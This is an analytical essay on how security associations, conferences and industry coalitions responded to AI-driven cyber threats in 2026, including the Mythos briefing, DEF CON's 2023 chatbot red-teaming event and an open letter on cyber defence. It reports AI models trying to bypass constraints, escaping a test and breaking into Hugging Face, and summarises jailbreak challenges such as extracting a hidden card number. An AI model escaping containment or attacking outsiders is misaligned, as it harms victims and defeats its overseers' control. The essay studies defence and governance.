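The Zero Day Clock, which measures how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability after its disclosure, may exaggerate how much faster they have become. According to the SANS press release, the average fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. If the clock groups flaws by the year of disclosure, part of this fall comes from the way it is calculated. Attackers have had seven years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2019, but by April 2026 they had had only about three months to exploit one disclosed that January, so the 2026 average couldn't include slower cases. A vendor's talk listed on Sessionize gives a recent average of seven days, many times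 longer than the clock's. Attackers have almost certainly become faster, but these figures are too uncertain for a CISO to safely promise the board a precise number of hours.

The tools the briefing recommends include products from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as OpenAnt, which comes from Evron's own company. Recommending OpenAnt is a mild conflict of interest, since it is open source, but a government agency would have avoided it.

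The briefing has little on AI systems that cause harm by themselves. One of its five critical risks is an "unmanaged AI agent attack surface", meaning agents that the security team doesn't know about or control. Including this risk would at least prompt a company to find such agents and cut their permissions. But "attack surface" implies that the agent is something for an attacker to use, and none of the five risks is a model that gets around its limits without an attacker.

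Another group of CISOs came closer. RSAC, a conference company, held sessions for its networks of security leaders that spring, and some participants had used Mythos. In *From the RSAC Global CISO Community*, Koetzle passed on their warning that the model might try to bypass constraints. She advised companies waiting for access to build strong sandboxes, test them with existing models, and "expect and practice for attempted escapes". She published this good advice while Anthropic was still deciding who would get Mythos next. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July.

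### What became of the briefing

Practitioners mostly liked it. Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter whose writer had co-written a book on managing vulnerabilities, called it one of the more comprehensive publications on the subject. Outside the profession, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), which reviews the city's surveillance technology, attached the publication to recommendations for the police as an analysis of coming threats.

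Vendors found the briefing useful as well. Phoenix Security wrote a companion playbook, and FireCompass advertised a webinar on "Mythos-ready" testing. In late November, a banner above the CSA's page for the briefing offered half-price training and certificate exams for Cyber Monday. By July, two of the briefing's contributors, Evron and Easterly, had also co-written *After Mythos* (Andress, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a consortium around AIUC, a startup that certifies and insures AI agents.

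The three main authors wanted something longer-lasting. Lee, in *Nobody writes the new playbooks alone*, imagined "a massive cybersecurity LLM made of CISOs", meaning a group that could answer questions no single company could. In May and June, the CSA held meetings in San Francisco, New York and Washington that drew hundreds of people. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not who said it. This makes it easier for a CISO to admit that something isn't working, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a claim came from a large bank or a salesman.

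The Cloud Security Alliance published the results in *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026), which is more sober than the April briefing. Participants doubted that defenders need a model like Mythos to find serious flaws. They thought older models, and even freely downloadable ones, were good enough with a proper "harness", the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions, tools and checks. The signatories of the June letter had said much the same about Mythos-class models, though the two groups may overlap.

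They also agreed that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the hard part. Companies now struggle to check which findings are real, get approval for a fix and install it without breaking anything. One proposed measure is the number of flaws a company fixes divided by the number it finds. For example, a team that finds 400 flaws a month and fixes 100 has a ratio of 0.25, and its backlog grows by 300 every month. Buying a model that finds more flaws would make the backlog grow faster.

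The CISOs agreed that a company needs an inventory of its AI agents. They could not agree on whether to treat an agent as equipment, as an extension of the person who created it or as something new. They also left open how to hold anyone accountable when an agent causes harm. The CSA published its summary on July 28, days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the discussions took place in May and June. Practitioners had therefore begun to take an interest in harm from agents before the incident, mostly as a problem of permissions and liability.

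### Four conferences and their owners

Practitioners are more likely to go to a conference than to join a learned society. The best-known conferences differ a good deal in who attends them and who profits from them.

| Event | Who runs it | Who attends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON, Las Vegas, since 1993 | Its founder, the hacker Jeff Moss | Hackers, hobbyists, students and off-duty professionals |
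| Black Hat USA, Las Vegas, since 1997 | Informa, a listed events company | Researchers and corporate security staff, over 23,000 people in 2026 |
| RSAC, San Francisco, since 1991 | A private company with investors led by Crosspoint Capital | Executives, vendors and officials, nearly 44,000 people in 2025 |
| AI Security Forum, Las Vegas and elsewhere, since 2023 | A small group from the AI safety field | About 200 people, by application |

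Moss also founded Black Hat, but sold it in 2005. S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) describes the two conferences as equal in size, but DomainTools guesses in its *Hacker Summer Camp Recap* that DEF CON draws at least twice as many people at about a tenth of the price. According to webMOBI's *DEF CON Hacking Conference* (2026), DEF CON tickets cost $560 to $600 in 2026, which is cheap enough for people whose employers won't pay.

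Money is more visible at Black Hat. Informa holds a separate AI event there, where a pass with lunch and a cocktail reception cost $2,499 in 2026. The AI Summit (2026) lists title, diamond, platinum and gold sponsors, nearly all of them security vendors. [un]prompted is a deliberate reaction to this kind of event, with the slogan "Let's take AI back from the marketers". [un]prompted charged practitioners $175.

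Some of the most influential meetings are private. The weekend before RSAC, about 80 chief executives, CISOs and former officials gather in Californian wine country to predict the next two or three years. They let a reporter in for the first time in March 2026 (Axios, *Inside Cyber Council, the toughest ticket for cybersecurity pros*, 2026). A group that small could agree on a statement quickly, but few practitioners would feel that it represented them.

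The AI Security Forum is the only one of the four that began out of fear of catastrophe. It grew out of the Existential InfoSec Forum in 2023, which was supported by EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two organisations in a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, according to *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum*. Anthropic's CISO was a speaker. *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024) argued that securing advanced AI was necessary to prevent a global catastrophe and might not happen in time. The 2025 programme covered stolen model weights, attacks on AI systems and "AI as an insider risk" (AI Security Forum, 2025). This is the broadest coverage of AI risk at any of these conferences, but the forum's audience is tiny. The organisers hold it near DEF CON, so interested hackers are already in the same city.

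### Hackers test chatbots, and AI repairs code

In August 2023, the AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON conference, organised a test in which 2,244 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. It worked with two non-profits and had the support of the White House. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models. Each participant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges without knowing which company's model was answering. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number. A student persuaded a model that 9 plus 10 is 21 by presenting it as an inside joke.

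Participants had more than 17,000 conversations with the models, and judges accepted about one attempt in six as successful. The test gave thousands of people their first experience of attacking an AI system and showed that ordinary conversation was often enough to succeed. But the full analysis took until the following spring and didn't identify which company's model had done worst, so customers couldn't use it to choose a safer model. In 2024, the organisers tried something closer to coordinated disclosure. Hackers reported flaws in a single open model, and its makers assessed the reports and paid for the good ones.

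The AI Cyber Challenge was a much larger project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced it at Black Hat in 2023 and held the semifinal and final at DEF CON in the next two years. Teams had to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities with no human help:

1. The organisers took real open-source programs that important services depend on, and planted flaws in them.
2. Each team's system searched the code, usually by combining a language model with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.
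3. To earn points for a flaw, the system had to produce an input that triggered it.
4. To earn more, it had to write a patch that removed the flaw without damaging the rest of the program.

In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. A year later, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million, and DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source.

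The SANS press release for the April briefing cites these 54 vulnerabilities as part of AI's rise in "offensive capabilities", but doesn't mention that the organisers had planted them. Planted flaws make scoring easier and may also be easier to find. Still, the improvement within a year was real, and the other 18 vulnerabilities were not planted.

This contest helped defenders more directly than anything else the conferences have done on AI. DEF CON hosted it, but a government agency set the rules and paid for most of it. AI companies gave access to their models.

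### Whether an event can speak for its audience

In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, AI dominated Black Hat. Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, found that both the talks and the vendors' booths focused heavily on AI and agents. ThreatCluster's *AI Threats Dominate Black Hat and DEF CON 2026 Discussions* (2026), a summary of coverage by The Register, mentions many conversations about rogue agents and the recent attacks on American water systems. Faile (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, explains that DEF CON's theme, "Agency", meant people's control over their own data and devices. Policy @ DEF CON (2026) had planned roundtables, crisis simulations and a survey.

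Tens of thousands of security professionals spent a week in one city just after the most alarming AI incident so far. Many of them talked about it, but they do not appear to have produced a joint statement. The companies' letter came out less than three weeks later, and the scientists' letter followed in October.

DEF CON attendees don't elect anyone to represent them, and there is no procedure for deciding what they think. Many would object if Moss spoke for them. RSAC avoids the problem with a disclaimer. Even Koetzle's advice, which RSAC's own groups of CISOs wrote and reviewed, is followed by a notice that it isn't RSAC's opinion.

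A conference organiser that takes a position speaks as the event's owner. In the 1990s, RSA Data Security ran the conference now called RSAC and campaigned there against the Clipper chip with posters that read "Sink Clipper". Many attendees agreed, but the company also sold encryption that Clipper would have competed with. An owner's decisions can also alienate participants. In January 2026, CISA said it would not take part in that year's RSAC, days after RSAC had named Easterly, the agency's former director, as chief executive.

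DEF CON has found a modest alternative, which is to publish what its attendees discover. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON Franklin published with the University of Chicago, has chapters on AI, DARPA's contest, biohacking and ransomware. The organisers choose what goes in, but they report findings that somebody demonstrated in public and don't need to claim that the audience agrees. They could also poll attendees on one precise question, such as whether developers should use an air gap when they test a model that can hack. The sample would be far from random, but the poll would still reveal more about practitioners' views on containment than the existing surveys, which hardly cover it.

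Conferences are also good places to recruit, as the Conficker group did in Atlanta without asking the audience to vote on anything.

### The companies' letter of August 27, 2026

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* opens with a warning that defenders have "a limited window". Its signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become much more common and sophisticated in the coming months. They argued that current security practice wouldn't be enough, that more defenders should have AI that can find and fix flaws, and that the response had to be global.

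| Addressed to | Main requests |
| --- | --- |
| Every organisation | Treat defence with the urgency of a serious incident, fix the most dangerous flaws first, limit permissions, check AI-generated code |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against the best AI, help operators of critical infrastructure install tools, share intelligence about attacks |
| Governments | Coordinate responses across borders, pay for the defence of essential services, widen access to defensive AI, punish attackers |
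| Frontier developers | Give defenders access to models, money, training and practical help, make AI agents traceable, share methods for monitoring them |

More than 100 organisations signed the letter at first. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130 signatories the next day, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later reported more than 150. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, CrowdStrike, Visa and Citigroup. Hugging Face, the victim of July's best-known attack, also signed, although the letter's organiser, OpenAI, made the models that had carried out the attack.

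There was evidence for the warning. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) describes an advisory that American agencies had issued nine days earlier about AI-generated scripts aimed at a type of industrial controller used by water utilities and factories. It also cites CrowdStrike's finding that, in the first half of the year, attackers had picked up 88% of newly published exploits within 48 hours. CrowdStrike, which signed the letter, sells protection against such attacks.

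Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* identified the letter's main weakness. Its signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines or funding amounts. They asked frontier developers for "significant funding", and the developers that signed could have specified an amount. A bank that signed could have promised to patch its external systems within a day, as some members of RSAC's groups already did.

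Other critics questioned the motives behind the letter. In *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo said that a developer who releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He suspected that the letter was partly meant to shift liability from AI developers to the organisations that would be attacked. Chris Hughes of Noma Security, whose newsletter had praised the April briefing, pointed out that many signatories earn more when companies spend more on security. He doubted that appeals would change much without market pressure and regulation.

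Gallagher accepted the technical warning but did not share the signatories' optimism that defenders could use AI to clear flaws that had accumulated for years. He replied that repairs in factories and utilities are "glacial" because operators have to schedule downtime and a machine that fails to restart can be hugely expensive. The CISOs at the CSA's meetings had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary companies.

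Unlike people who want AI to slow down, Aviv Nahum of Above Security concluded that defenders should assume attackers will get capable models anyway, and should automate their own work. That is a reasonable way to plan for criminals, but it doesn't help when a developer's own model escapes from a test and carries out an attack the developer could have prevented.

The letter's signatories mentioned neither the containment of models nor the break-in at Hugging Face, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) connected the letter to that attack. Their closest requests to developers were for traceable agents, continuous monitoring and "authorized testing". Dana Simberkoff of AvePoint told Alger that before anyone tests such systems against real infrastructure, she would want an independent review, technical barriers,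 a separate monitoring team, compulsory reporting, and liability rules that don't leave the victim to pay. Her conditions are more specific than anything the signatories asked of frontier developers.

### Two standing coalitions

The signatories had no permanent staff or programme, but many already belonged to coalitions that did. Google and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation. Its dozens of members include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its working groups cover the AI supply chain, preparing defenders, governance and the secure design of agents, and they do much of their drafting publicly on GitHub. Early in 2026, the coalition published a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI agents to other software, which engineers can use immediately when, for example,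 they connect an agent to a company mailbox.

The Frontier Model Forum is smaller, and its work is closer to the third kind of AI risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the member companies agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The Forum's staff publish on testing models for dangerous abilities and on how developers should manage severe risks, and in 2026 they published security practices for agents.

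That agreement should have been useful in July 2026, when several members' models had been attacking outsiders. The exchanges are confidential, so the public can't tell whether it was. Anthropic went back and checked its own tests after OpenAI's public disclosure. A private warning might have prompted that check earlier, but OpenAI may have had nothing to share until it understood what had happened.

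The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader membership and more open methods than the Frontier Model Forum, but it focuses on protecting AI systems from attackers. The Forum covers more of what AI systems might do by themselves, but its members are the companies that build them. Neither group is well placed to declare that a member was careless.

### Speed, sales and the companies' reply

These ratings are as rough as the earlier ones.

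| Body | Competence | Independence | Standing with the profession | Access | Speed and permanence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSA and SANS | Strong in security, growing in AI | Moderate, both sell training | High | Through members | Days, lasting |
| DEF CON | Very strong at finding flaws | Fairly high | Very high among hackers | Depends on who brings models | Mostly annual, lasting |
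| Black Hat and RSAC | Strong | Limited by sponsors and exhibitors | High in companies | Through attendees | Mostly annual, though RSAC's groups are faster |
| AI Security Forum | Strong in both security and AI safety | Moderate, few donors | Little known | Good contacts with developers | Small, recent |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Strong | Low on its members' conduct | Moderate | Good | Months, lasting |
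| Frontier Model Forum | Very strong on models | Very low on its members' conduct | Low among practitioners | Excellent | Months, lasting |

The associations did best on speed and standing, where universities and learned societies are weakest. An association that sells courses benefits when people feel they have fallen behind, as the April briefing told them they had. But the briefing mainly advised them to try tools they could often get for free, and a bank or hospital that followed this advice would probably be safer.

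The conflict is more serious for company coalitions. The companies would reply that they can't be left out, because only they have the models and money that defenders need. They are partly right. CISA waited about two months for Mythos, and RSAC members who had used it said it found combinations of flaws that they doubted conventional methods would have caught. In April, OpenAI offered defenders $10 million in credits for using its models, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The US government's AI centre gets the same amount in a year.

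The reply is less convincing about models than about money. The CSA's participants thought older and downloadable models were enough for expert-level work, and Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its own break-in. Credits also mainly cover finding flaws and drafting fixes. A small water utility may already know that its controllers are 20 years old but lack an engineer to replace them and a spare machine to run in the meantime. Cash would help it far more than credits, which cost the developer less than their face value and introduce customers to the developer's product.

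Developers can also provide money without deciding how others spend it. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum and several foundations set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, with grants initially administered by an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute. A similar fund for defenders could pay for repairs at hospitals and utilities without giving the contributing companies a say in how anyone investigates their escaped models.
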